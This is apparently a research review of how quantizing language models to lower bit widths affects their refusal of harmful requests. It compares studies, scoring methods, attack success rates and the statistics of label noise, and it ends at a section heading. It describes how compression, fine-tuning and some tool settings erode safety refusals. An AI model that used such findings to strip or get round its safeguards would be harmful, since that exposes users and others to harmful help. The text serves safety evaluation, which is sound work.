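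Greedy decoding isn't always repeatable on a busy server. Computers round after each addition, so the same numbers can give slightly different totals when added in a different order, and the order can depend on which other requests share the batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can decide which one the model picks. Larsen ran five greedy passes in batches of 32 and got identical text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed with batch conditions. The standard software reproduced 22 of the changes, while a version whose results don't depend on the batch reproduced none.

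Sampling adds more noise. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received at least two different labels over the 20 runs. With the temperature fixed at 0, the range was 5% to 12%, and at 1 it was 13% to 24%. Part of this disagreement comes from the middle label, "partly complying". Averaged over the four models, the share of prompts with differing labels was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

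A prompt counts as changed if just one of its 20 labels differs, so these percentages grow with the number of runs and shouldn't be read as error rates for a single comparison. The instability is also concentrated in borderline requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests had fewer than 16 of 20 labels in agreement, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did.

Quantization is a different kind of disturbance, so Kaya also measured refusal when rounding has almost no effect on the model. Three models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply prefilled. At 8 bits, the likelihood that each build assigned to ordinary text was practically unchanged, so the 8-bit build serves as a null, a comparison in which no real effect is expected. In the table, churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction, and shift is the change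 in the rate of harmful replies.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Churn at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Shift at 8 bits, in points | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Churn at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Churn between two sampled runs of the original | 15.1% | 18.9% | not measured |

The 8-bit builds changed the text of most replies and up to a tenth of the labels, but none of the net shifts differed significantly from zero. Kaya attributes this to many prefilled replies being close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A small error changes an early token, which changes the rest of the reply, sometimes towards harm and sometimes away from it.

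Rounding steps at 8 bits are about 17 times smaller than at 4 bits, so an 8-bit null measures how much label noise a small error causes, but not what an arbitrary error as large as 4-bit rounding would do.

### Why the shift matters and churn doesn't

Kaya's 4-bit results for Qwen2.5-3B show how to separate the two quantities. By the judge's labels, the 562 prompts divide as follows:

| | Build harmful | Build not harmful |
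|---|---|---|
| **Original harmful** | 68 | 33 |
| **Original not harmful** | 68 | 393 |

Of the 562 prompts, the original gave a harmful reply to 68 + 33 = 101 (18.0%), and the build gave one to 68 + 68 = 136 (24.2%). The shift is (68 − 33)/562, or +6.2 percentage points. Churn is (68 + 33)/562, or 18.0%.

McNemar's test measures how easily such a shift could arise by chance. It ignores the 461 prompts whose label stayed the same, since they aren't evidence of a shift in either direction. If quantization had no net effect, each of the 101 changed labels would be equally likely to go either way. The expected split would be 50.5 to 50.5, with a standard deviation of √101/2, or about 5. A count of 68 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected value, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of about 0.0006. Kaya tested three models and corrected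 for the added chance of a false positive, which raised the probability to 0.0019.

Llama-3.2-3B had slightly more churn at 4 bits, with 104 changed labels, but 52 changed in each direction, so its shift was zero. Judged by churn alone, the two builds would seem equally affected, even though only one had become more likely to produce harmful replies.

Pairing the prompts also makes the test more sensitive. If the two rates for Qwen2.5-3B had come from separate sets of 562 prompts, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.4 points. With the same prompts it is about 1.8, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel. A small study can still miss a shift of six points. With 100 prompts and the same proportions, the changed labels would split about 6 to 12, and a split that uneven happens by chance about a quarter of the time.

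A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that a build is unchanged. Kaya calls a build equivalent to its original only if the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely within 5 points of zero.

### A shift of 6 points or 19?

A paired test accounts for random changes but can't correct a judge that misses harm more often in one version than in the other. To check for this, Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which reply came from which version. On Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit shift was +19.4 points by the human labels, +6.2 by the judge and +11.0 by Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels replies as safe or unsafe. All three show more harm in the 4-bit version, but the largest increase is about three times the smallest.

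Overall, the judge marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Truncation probably accounts for much of this gap. Kaya stopped each reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the model's 4-bit replies reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, began to comply and were then cut off. Such a reply counted as harmful under the human labels once it had clearly started to help, while the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones.

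The human figure is uncertain because Kaya labelled only a sample of the pairs on which the judge had given both replies the same label. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya included all 101 pairs in which the judge had called only one reply harmful, but only 25 of the 68 in which it had called both harmful and 25 of the 393 in which it had called both harmless. Each sampled pair from the group of 393 stands for almost 16 prompts, so a single one in which only the build's reply is harmful adds 2.8 points to the estimated shift. Among the 101 pairs, the human labels found harm only in the build's reply 34 times and only in the original's 9 times, which contributes 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from the 50 sampled pairs, so the 95% interval is wide, from +6.0 to +33.4. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size isn't, particularly since Kaya was the only person who labelled the replies.

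Truncation doesn't seem to have caused the shift. When Kaya tripled the limit to 384 tokens on 150 of the prompts, the judge's estimate rose from +4.0 to +6.0 points. Longer replies would still make future comparisons easier to interpret, because fewer labels would depend on guessing how an unfinished answer continues.

### Why gibberish needs its own label

Kharinaev and colleagues had their annotators label gibberish as an error, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much this matters at 2 bits. ("Refusal removed" is a 16-bit copy without its refusal direction, and QUIK is a method that leaves the most sensitive values unrounded.)

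| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.59% | 7.36% | 1.34% | 0.69% |
| Refusal removed | 58.67% | 37.03% | 2.75% | 1.53% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 90.75% | 7.77% | 0.93% | 0.52% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 78.81% | 13.45% | 1.44% | 6.28% |

The QuIP# build's share of safe replies was 11.8 points lower than the original's, but unsafe replies account for only 6.1 points of the fall, and errors account for most of the rest. A keyword rule would find no refusal in the gibberish and count it as compliance, giving a combined share of 19.7% for harmful and broken replies. A judge that looked only for harmful content could count the same gibberish as safe and hide the damage. Both labels would be wrong, because a broken reply neither helps a user cause harm nor shows that the model still recognizes and declines a harmful request. Gibberish can also make a more damaged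 build look safer if it replaces answers that would have been harmful.

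## At what bit width does refusal fail?

An early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), concluded that quantizing a model to 4 bits preserves its trustworthiness, while going down to 3 bits tends to reduce it significantly. The study compressed three models with five techniques and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness. According to its project page, 13-billion-parameter models quantized to 8 bits lost less than 3 points on every metric. Moderate quantization improved some scores, such as those for ethics and fairness.

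The scores come from DecodingTrust, a general benchmark of trustworthiness, according to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026). None of the eight aspects was refusal. Hong and colleagues treated refusal mainly as a complication. They marked the results where the refusal rate changed by more than 10%, because a refusal doesn't show the model's opinions or knowledge. A quantized model could therefore keep good trust scores and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

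Later work also casts doubt on the conclusion that trustworthiness holds at 4 bits. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) tested Llama-2-13B-Chat at 8, 4 and 3 bits. Both AWQ and GPTQ held up at 8 bits, but GPTQ's scores fell by more than 10% at 4 and 3 bits, while AWQ was more robust. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports that GPTQ was the steadier method for Qwen2.5 models, and that bit width made little difference over the range tested. Whether trustworthiness holds at 4 bits therefore depends on the model and the method, and these findings concern trustworthiness rather than refusal.

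### Six models on the GGUF ladder

Kadadekar's audit measures refusal directly and in smaller steps. It covers six models from four families: Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. It includes seven GGUF levels, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, as well as five AWQ and six GPTQ builds, all at 4 bits. In total, it tests 51 combinations of model and format, six of which are baselines.

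For each combination, Kadadekar ran 735 prompts to measure quality and 468 to measure safety, with fixed decoding settings. The safety prompts include harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreak prompts, and questions about truthfulness and social bias. Google's Gemma 3 12B was the main judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the replies as a check. Most of the reported changes in refusal are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each refusal rate comes from about 220 prompts and that one prompt changes it by 0.45 percentage points.

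Kadadekar compared each build with the 16-bit version of the same model or, if there was none, with the most precise version available. The Q8_0 results cover only four of the six models, perhaps because the Q8_0 build was the baseline for the other two. In that case, the study couldn't detect any refusals that those two models lost between 16 and 8 bits.

A build is flagged in the table below if refusal fell by at least 10 points while quality fell by no more than 2 points, or by no more than 5 in a milder category. Kadadekar rejected builds after comparing the direct safety results with the judge's labels. The bits per weight are llama.cpp's figures for Llama-3.1-8B and will differ slightly for these smaller models.

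| File type | Bits per weight | Models | Largest change in judged refusal, in points | Flagged | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 4 | 2.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6 | 1.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 6 | 2.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 6 | 2.73 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 6 | 8.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 6 | 16.36 | 2 | 3 |

From Q8_0 to Q4_K_M, the largest change in judged refusal in any one model stays below 3 points, with no trend. It then triples at Q3_K_S and doubles again at Q2_K. These figures don't show direction, so each change could be a rise or a fall in refusal.

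Noise could easily explain the first four rows. A change of 2.73 points is six of the 220 prompts. Kadadekar doesn't report how many labels changed in these builds, but if 5% of them, or 11, changed at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of √11, or 3.3 prompts, and the largest of six such changes would reach six prompts about a third of the time. Noise is a poor explanation for the 16.36-point change at Q2_K, which is 36 prompts. Even if 100 labels had changed at random, a net change of 36 would be 3.6 standard deviations from zero. The change at Q3_K_S is 18 prompts, which would be 2.8 standard deviations from zero if 40 labels had changed at random. That is suggestive, allowing for six comparisons.

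The audit's other measure of refusal, which appears to rely on keywords, shows whether refusal rose or fell in the flagged builds. By this measure, refusal fell by 13.6 points in Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S. No model's judged refusal changed by more than 8.2 points at that level, so at least 5 of the 13.6 points depend on how the replies were scored. At Q2_K, refusal fell by 12.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 11.4 in Mistral-7B, although the quality of their text stayed close to the baseline. Three of the six builds at Q2_K, the lowest level tested, passed.

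Kadadekar recommends Q5_K_M as a cautious minimum, below which every model needs its own check. There is little evidence for setting the minimum there rather than one step lower, at Q4_K_M. The largest change is the same at both levels, and they differ only by one rejected build. That build may be the Mistral-7B file for which the keyword rule and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

The table also applies only to k-quants. In the same audit, judged refusal changed by up to 57 points in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds, far more than in Q2_K builds, which use fewer bits.

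### Down to 2 bits, with fine-tuning in the mix

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat to as low as 2 bits. They measured the attack success rate on AdvBench, which was 0.3% for the original model. Most of the methods they tested also fine-tune the model on ordinary conversations from UltraChat. The last row shows their own repair method, which trains a quantized model to prefer the original model's replies to its own.

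| Method | Fine-tunes the model? | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | No | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| AQLM | Yes | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| LLM-QAT | Yes, all weights | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| QLoRA | Yes, small added matrices | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| Q-resafe | Yes, for safety | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

The attack success rate rises at every step in every row. In the three methods that fine-tune on ordinary conversations, it jumps from 0.3% to between 15% and 42% at 8 bits. Fine-tuning is a more likely cause of this jump than rounding alone, because 8-bit rounding barely changes the weights. Chen and colleagues separately fine-tuned the 16-bit model on ten harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% without any quantization. But they don't report the rate for the 16-bit model after fine-tuning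 on UltraChat, so the effects of fine-tuning and rounding at 8 bits can't be separated from the table.

The system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation, may also have contributed to the gap. The fine-tuned builds ran with one that told the model to always execute users' instructions. For tests before fine-tuning, the paper describes system prompts "designed to generate safe responses". If the original's 0.3% comes from such a test, part of the gap is due to the prompt.

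Comparisons along a row are safer, because the fine-tuning data and the prompt should stay the same while the bit width changes. For the three methods that fine-tune on UltraChat, going from 8 to 4 bits adds only 0.6 to 1.8 points, while going from 4 to 3 adds 8.5 to 25 and going from 3 to 2 adds 11.5 to 14.7. In Chen and colleagues' figures, the steepest rise comes between 4 and 3 bits for AWQ and QLoRA, but the rise from 3 to 2 bits is slightly larger for AQLM and LLM-QAT. Their text says that the steepest rise comes between 4 and 3 bits, which matches the figures only for the first two methods.

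The AWQ row is the easiest to interpret because AWQ involves no fine-tuning. Its rate rises by 6.9 points from 8 to 4 bits, then by 12.1 and 9.1 points over the next two reductions. Even in this row, the 8-bit rate of 10.5% is puzzlingly high for a model that started at 0.3%. That rate also isn't comparable with the 39.1% and 42.4% that the same paper reports elsewhere for AWQ at 8 and 4 bits, because those come from an attack that tries many sampling settings and keeps the most successful reply.

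The 2-bit results are also less reliable because Chen and colleagues appear to have scored attacks by searching for refusal phrases, which counts gibberish as success. They checked their scores for 8-bit and 4-bit builds against HarmBench's classifier, which gave nearly the same rates (41.5% instead of 42.4% at 4 bits). They report no such check at 3 or 2 bits, where broken replies are more likely. Some of the rise in attack success at the lowest bit widths may therefore come from broken replies rather than a loss of refusal.

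### Why failure can be sudden

In both studies, refusal changes little down to about 4 bits for most methods, then changes rapidly at lower bit widths. A simple model of a single decision shows how this can happen even though rounding error grows steadily.

Suppose that a reply depends on one choice, between a first token that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. The model gives each token a score, and under greedy decoding the higher score wins. Let the refusal lead by 2, a margin that makes it e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the compliant opening. Quantization then adds an error to this margin. If the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the refusal loses whenever the error is below −2, which has the probability

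P(flip) = Φ(−2/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, so let σ double as well, starting from an arbitrary 0.5 at 5 bits.

| Bits | Noise σ | Flips with margin 2 | Flips with margin 4 | Flips if half the prompts have margin 1 and half margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.003% | almost 0 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 7.9% |
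| 3 | 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% | 16% | 28% |

With a margin of 2, going from 5 to 4 bits doubles the noise but multiplies the chance of a flip by about 700, because the tail of a normal distribution thins quickly. In a test with 220 prompts, there would almost certainly be no flips at 5 bits, about 5 at 4 bits and about 35 at 3 bits. At 8 bits, the noise would be 0.06 and the margin 32 standard deviations, so rounding would practically never change the choice.

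Doubling the margin has the same effect as adding a bit, so a model with a margin of 4 behaves at 3 bits as a model with a margin of 2 does at 4 bits. Safety training that produces a larger margin therefore lowers the bit width at which refusal fails, as does a quantization method with less noise at the same bit width. As the last column shows, refusal fails more gradually on a mixture of easy and borderline prompts, because the model stops refusing the borderline prompts at higher bit widths than the easy ones.

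The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- One choice decides the whole reply. Real models can begin to refuse and then comply, or the reverse.
- The error in the margin doubles with each bit. The rounding step itself grows slightly faster than that, and errors that pass through dozens of layers needn't grow in proportion to it.
- Only two openings compete. With enough noise some third token may win, and the reply may turn into gibberish.
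- The error is equally likely to help or hurt refusal.

The last assumption, that the error averages zero, means a refusal can never have more than a 50% chance of flipping, however large the noise. Some quantized models lose more than half their refusals. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 62 points, and *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates falling from above 90% to below 20% in some models with a 2-bit cache. Random noise around an unchanged margin can't produce such losses. Either the error pushed the model towards compliance on average, or it damaged the model so badly that its behaviour is no longer a choice between refusing and complying.

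There is also some indirect evidence that a margin can shrink before any refusals disappear. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) examined six models at 16 bits, 8 bits and 4 bits (NF4). They estimated which words each model's internal state was ready to produce just before the reply began, then counted those related to danger and those related to compliance. They measured separation as the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one.

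At 8 bits, the separation by danger words changed by no more than 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, compliance words shifted towards the harmful prompts by 0.04 to 0.05 in the three standard Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), but none of them refused less often. The toy model would predict this if the margins had narrowed but stayed above zero. Word counts only roughly approximate a margin, though, and Prosvirnin and colleagues caution that polite refusals share some words with compliant answers.

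### Exceptions on both sides

If margins differ between models and noise differs between methods, no single bit width should mark the point of failure, and the results bear this out. Some models lose refusals well above 3 bits. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on the 520 AdvBench requests, at 16 bits, at 8 bits with LLM.int8() and at 4 bits with NF4. At 4 bits, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse rose significantly in four models:

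| Model | Change in non-refusal at 4 bits, in points | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | +4.0 | 4.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | +9.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | +6.2 | 17.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +18.5 | 28.1% |

The other four models changed by 1.2 points or less, in both directions. Averaged over all eight, non-refusal rose by 4.7 points. Abbas and colleagues corrected their automatic labels with the help of two human annotators and estimated that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. Part of the rise in non-refusal wasn't harmful, as small models often neither refuse nor give a useful answer.

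SmolLM2-1.7B refused 10.2 percentage points more of the harmful requests at 8 bits than at 16, while none of the other seven models changed significantly. The 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), rounds activations as well as weights, and Abbas and colleagues found that its output depends on which prompts share a batch. In all three models they tested for this, changing the order of the batch changed some of the 8-bit replies. The 10-point increase may therefore come more from this method than from storing weights in 8 bits.

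Other models keep their refusals at 4 bits or lower. Prosvirnin and colleagues gave their models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and graded the replies with its own scoring model. The results for the four models without special safety edits show no loss at 4 bits:

| Model | Refusal at 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Harmful replies at 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
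| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 35.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Qwen3-1.7B refused slightly more at 4 bits, while SmolLM2-1.7B refused far less, even though the models are about the same size and both studies used NF4. The prompts and scoring differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that bit width predicts little unless the model is also known. Abbas and colleagues cite Prasad and Pal (2026), who found standard 4-bit quantization close to neutral for safety in most models. Even at 2 bits, safety declined without collapsing in the QuIP# build that Kharinaev and colleagues tested, which gave less than twice as many unsafe replies as the original model.

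Bits per weight is a more exact measure than nominal width, but it doesn't give a clear threshold for refusal failure either. Among the formats Kaya compared, neither bits per weight nor the loss in likelihood consistently predicted which formats caused larger shifts in safety behaviour. MXFP4 reduced likelihood the most in every model but didn't always cause the largest shift.

Storage size matters when comparing results at the lowest bit widths, because Q2_K, despite its name, uses about 3.16 bits per weight. Storing every weight in 2 bits, with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group of 128 weights, would use 2.25. In bits per weight, Kadadekar's Q2_K models are closer to Chen and colleagues' 3-bit models than to their 2-bit models, so the Q2_K results don't show that a model can withstand true 2-bit storage.

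The evidence therefore supports a range for K-quants, not a general threshold. In the six small models that Kadadekar tested, refusal stayed nearly unchanged down to Q4_K_M (about 4.9 bits per weight), but some of them showed clear losses at Q3_K_S (about 3.6). Kadadekar tested no formats in between, such as Q3_K_L, so those models could begin to fail anywhere in that gap.

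## Which quantization method keeps the most refusal at the same bit width?

No method keeps the most refusal on every model. At 4 bits, most studies find that AWQ changes refusal only slightly, but Kadadekar's audit includes an AWQ build whose refusal rate fell by 62 percentage points. Plain rounding did worse than AWQ in a direct comparison on two Qwen3 models. The ranking of the other methods varies by model.

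### Heavy losses in one audit

Kadadekar rejected four of five AWQ builds and five of six GPTQ builds, compared with one of six Q4_K_M builds. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an unreviewed project report on the same 51 combinations, gives results for individual models. It also confirms that the audit measured refusal directly by using a program to search the replies to 100 AdvBench requests and 120 jailbreak prompts for about 15 stock phrases. An LLM judge labelled refusals separately.

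The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points. AutoAWQ, the program that made the AWQ builds, couldn't process Phi-2.

| Model | Keywords: Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ | Judge: Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.2 | −61.8 | −68.2 | −0.5 | −37.4 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.0 | −22.7 | −20.9 | 0.0 | −22.7 | −21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.1 | −24.5 | −47.7 | −1.3 | −16.4 | −29.5 |
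| Phi-2 | −3.6 | no build | −55.5 | +2.7 | no build | −28.1 |

In most of these builds, the judge measured a smaller drop in refusal than the keyword rule did. For the GPTQ build of Phi-2, the keyword rule counted refusals on 3.2% of the prompts and the judge counted them on 41.9%. But even by the judge's count, refusal fell by 16 to 44 points in AWQ and GPTQ builds, and hardly fell in Q4_K_M builds.

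Kadadekar reports a largest judged change of 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Both are larger than any change in the table, so they must come from the 7B models or from a different way of combining the labels.

Measured by the keyword rule, the two 7B models lost less refusal. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 14 points with AWQ and 19 with GPTQ, and Mistral-7B lost 15.9 with AWQ and 12.3 with GPTQ. The Mistral figures mean little, because the keyword rule counted only 23.6% of the baseline's replies as refusals, while the judge counted 91.3%.

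These results don't clearly show that GPTQ is worse than AWQ at keeping refusals. Five models were tested with both methods. When refusals were counted by keywords, GPTQ lost more of them in three models and AWQ lost more in two. The difference is clearest in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the 95% interval for the refusal rate is 52.7% to 65.0% with AWQ and 30.5% to 42.7% with GPTQ. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two intervals overlap.

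### Little change in nine other models

Prasad and Pal reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026). They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran the models at six temperatures from 0 to 1, which produced about 322,000 replies across 161 configurations. Six safety models judged the replies together.

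At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard quantization is usually neutral for safety and can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

Their design changes the method along with the bit width and includes no 4-bit GPTQ build, so it can't show whether AWQ or GPTQ keeps more refusal at 4 bits. Their results therefore conflict directly with Kadadekar's only on AWQ.

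A smaller test also found little effect. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* used the English prompts of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. Gemma-7B gave safe replies to 92.9% of them at full precision, 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. Both changes are smaller than the full-precision standard deviation of 1.5 points. With AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B fell 2.7 points, from 83.3% to 80.6%, which is also less than its standard deviation of 3.3 points. About half of that fall came from invalid replies rather than unsafe ones.

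Temperature had a different effect from quantization in Prasad and Pal's tests. Raising it made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Their measure of instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1. Labels also became less stable as the temperature rose in Larsen's tests of unquantized models, but compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because some replies no longer made sense. An average rate therefore may not show that a user who asks again could get a different answer.

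Quantization and temperature did not generally worsen each other's effects. Prasad and Pal's index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means the two together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. They recommend sampling several replies per prompt before making any safety claim about a model that will run at a high temperature.

### Why do the results differ?

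Kadadekar's Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ builds came from the same models and answered the same prompts, so neither the models nor the prompts can explain the gap between formats within the audit. Both could still contribute to the difference between the two studies. More than half of Kadadekar's refusal prompts were jailbreaks, for example, and four of the six models had fewer than 4 billion parameters. A low refusal rate before quantization could explain the loss in SmolLM3-3B, but not in Llama-3.2-1B, which refused 94% of the prompts before quantization and then lost more refusals than any other model.

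Storage size doesn't explain the gap either. Banterhearts counts AWQ and GPTQ as about 4 bits per weight and Q4_K_M as 4.85. But the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B uses fewer bits than AWQ and still refused 80.0% of the prompts, as measured by keywords, compared with 31.8% for AWQ. The count of 4 bits is also too low for a small model. The programs that make AWQ and GPTQ builds normally leave the token embedding table at 16 bits, and in Llama-3.2-1B that table holds about a fifth of the weights. With the rest at about 4.2 bits, the whole build averages 6.7 bits per weight, more than Q4_K_M uses.

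All 11 builds used default settings, with groups of 128 weights. The defaults probably supplied generic calibration text with few or no harmful requests, but other people's AWQ builds usually rely on similar text. In Lin and colleagues' test, AWQ's perplexity depended little on the choice of calibration text, even at 3 bits, so that choice seems unlikely to have removed 62 points of refusal at 4 bits. It could matter more for GPTQ, which fits its rounding closely to the calibration text.

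Individual builds can also be faulty. In the MultiJail test, a Gemma-7B build made with SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights, gave invalid replies to 99.8% of the prompts, while the other four quantized versions worked normally. Kadadekar made only one build per model and method, and both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality as well as refusals, which could indicate a fault. But all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds refused less often than their baselines, so a shared cause, such as a setting or a program, is more likely than 11 separate faults.

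A change of judge may have inflated some of the judged losses in refusal. For the two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B appears to have labelled the GGUF builds, while Gemma 3 12B labelled the AWQ and GPTQ builds. The change of judge can't explain all the losses, because Gemma labelled every build of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 and still found losses of 16 to 30 points. All the flagged builds also stayed flagged when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Gemma as the judge.

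The difference in software is the most serious remaining alternative to a real effect of AWQ and GPTQ. The GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers. The baselines appear to belong to the GGUF group, so every comparison of an AWQ or GPTQ build with its baseline involves a change of program as well as a change of weights.

The difference could affect the chat template, which marks where the user's request ends and the reply begins. Ollama normally applies the template automatically, while Transformers applies it only if the tester's code specifies it. Without the template, a chat model may treat a harmful request as text to continue, much as a base model does, and refuse less often. Banterhearts reports using the same prompt templates for both groups, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't prove that the models received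 identical tokens.

Two side results suggest that something other than rounding changed:

- **Answer quality.** The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B scored more than 8 points above the original on BERTScore, which measures similarity to reference answers. Rounding has no obvious way of improving a model that much. Banterhearts attributes the gain to compliance with harmful requests, but the quality prompts were ordinary tasks such as summaries, questions and code. A different reply format would explain it better.
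- **The refusal direction.** It barely moved in any AWQ or GPTQ build. Its cosine similarity to the original direction, which is 1 when the two are identical, stayed above 0.97 even in the build that lost 68 points.

Neither result proves that a template was missing. A direct test would be to run the 16-bit models in Transformers on the same 220 prompts. If they also refused less often there, the software would account for part of the loss and quantization for the rest. Without that test, Kadadekar's results show that these builds were unsafe as run, but they are weak evidence that AWQ or GPTQ removes refusals in general. The evidence is especially weak for AWQ, which other studies have tested more often at 4 bits.

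### The best 4-bit method for Llama is the worst for Mistral

Kharinaev and colleagues compared quantization methods on two models with the same prompts and judge. They measured the share of safe replies on XSafety, an existing set of safety questions, and on OpenSafetyMini, their own set of 1,067 harder questions. These scores measure refusal only indirectly, because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. The table gives the results for OpenSafetyMini.

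| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

At 4 bits, QUIK preserved almost all of Llama's safety but lowered Mistral's by 8.4 points. AWQ was the best method for Mistral, with a loss of 1.7 points, and the second best for Llama, with a loss of 3.6 points. Most of these differences are too large to be noise. If a tenth of the labels changed at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so AWQ's loss on Llama is probably real, while its loss on Mistral could be due to chance.

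XSafety results are similar for Mistral, where AWQ scored 89.9% and QUIK 83.2%, but on Llama both methods scored 93.2%. Two methods can therefore look equally safe on an easier set of questions even when a harder set shows a difference.

QUIK's success on Llama may be partly due to the sensitive values it leaves unrounded, but it leaves such values unrounded in Mistral too. Because of this extra precision, QUIK also doesn't use exactly the same amount of storage as the other 4-bit methods. Kaya likewise found that the format with the largest shift varied by model.

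At 2 bits, AQLM was safer than QuIP# by 4.8 points on Llama and 7.8 on Mistral, and the order was the same on XSafety. AQLM at 2 bits was also safer than QuIP# at 4 bits on Llama, and safer than QUIK at 4 bits on Mistral. Going from 4 bits to 2, QuIP# lost almost nothing on Llama but another 9.4 points on Mistral. For these models, choosing a method by bit width alone could mean choosing the less safe build.

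A comparison of quantization methods needs open-ended replies, because a model can pick the safe answer on a multiple-choice test and still help with a harmful request. In the same study, the Llama copy without its refusal direction scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the original. But only 63.3% of that copy's open-ended replies on OpenSafetyMini were safe. A quantization method could therefore remove most refusals without lowering a SafetyBench score.

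The later version of the study extends the comparison to 66 quantized variants, made with four post-training and two quantization-aware methods. Again, no method was best across all models, bit widths and tests. Models made with the two quantization-aware methods, QLoRA and ordinary training with rounded weights (the "straight-through estimator"), were less safe.

### Plain 4-bit rounding does worse than AWQ

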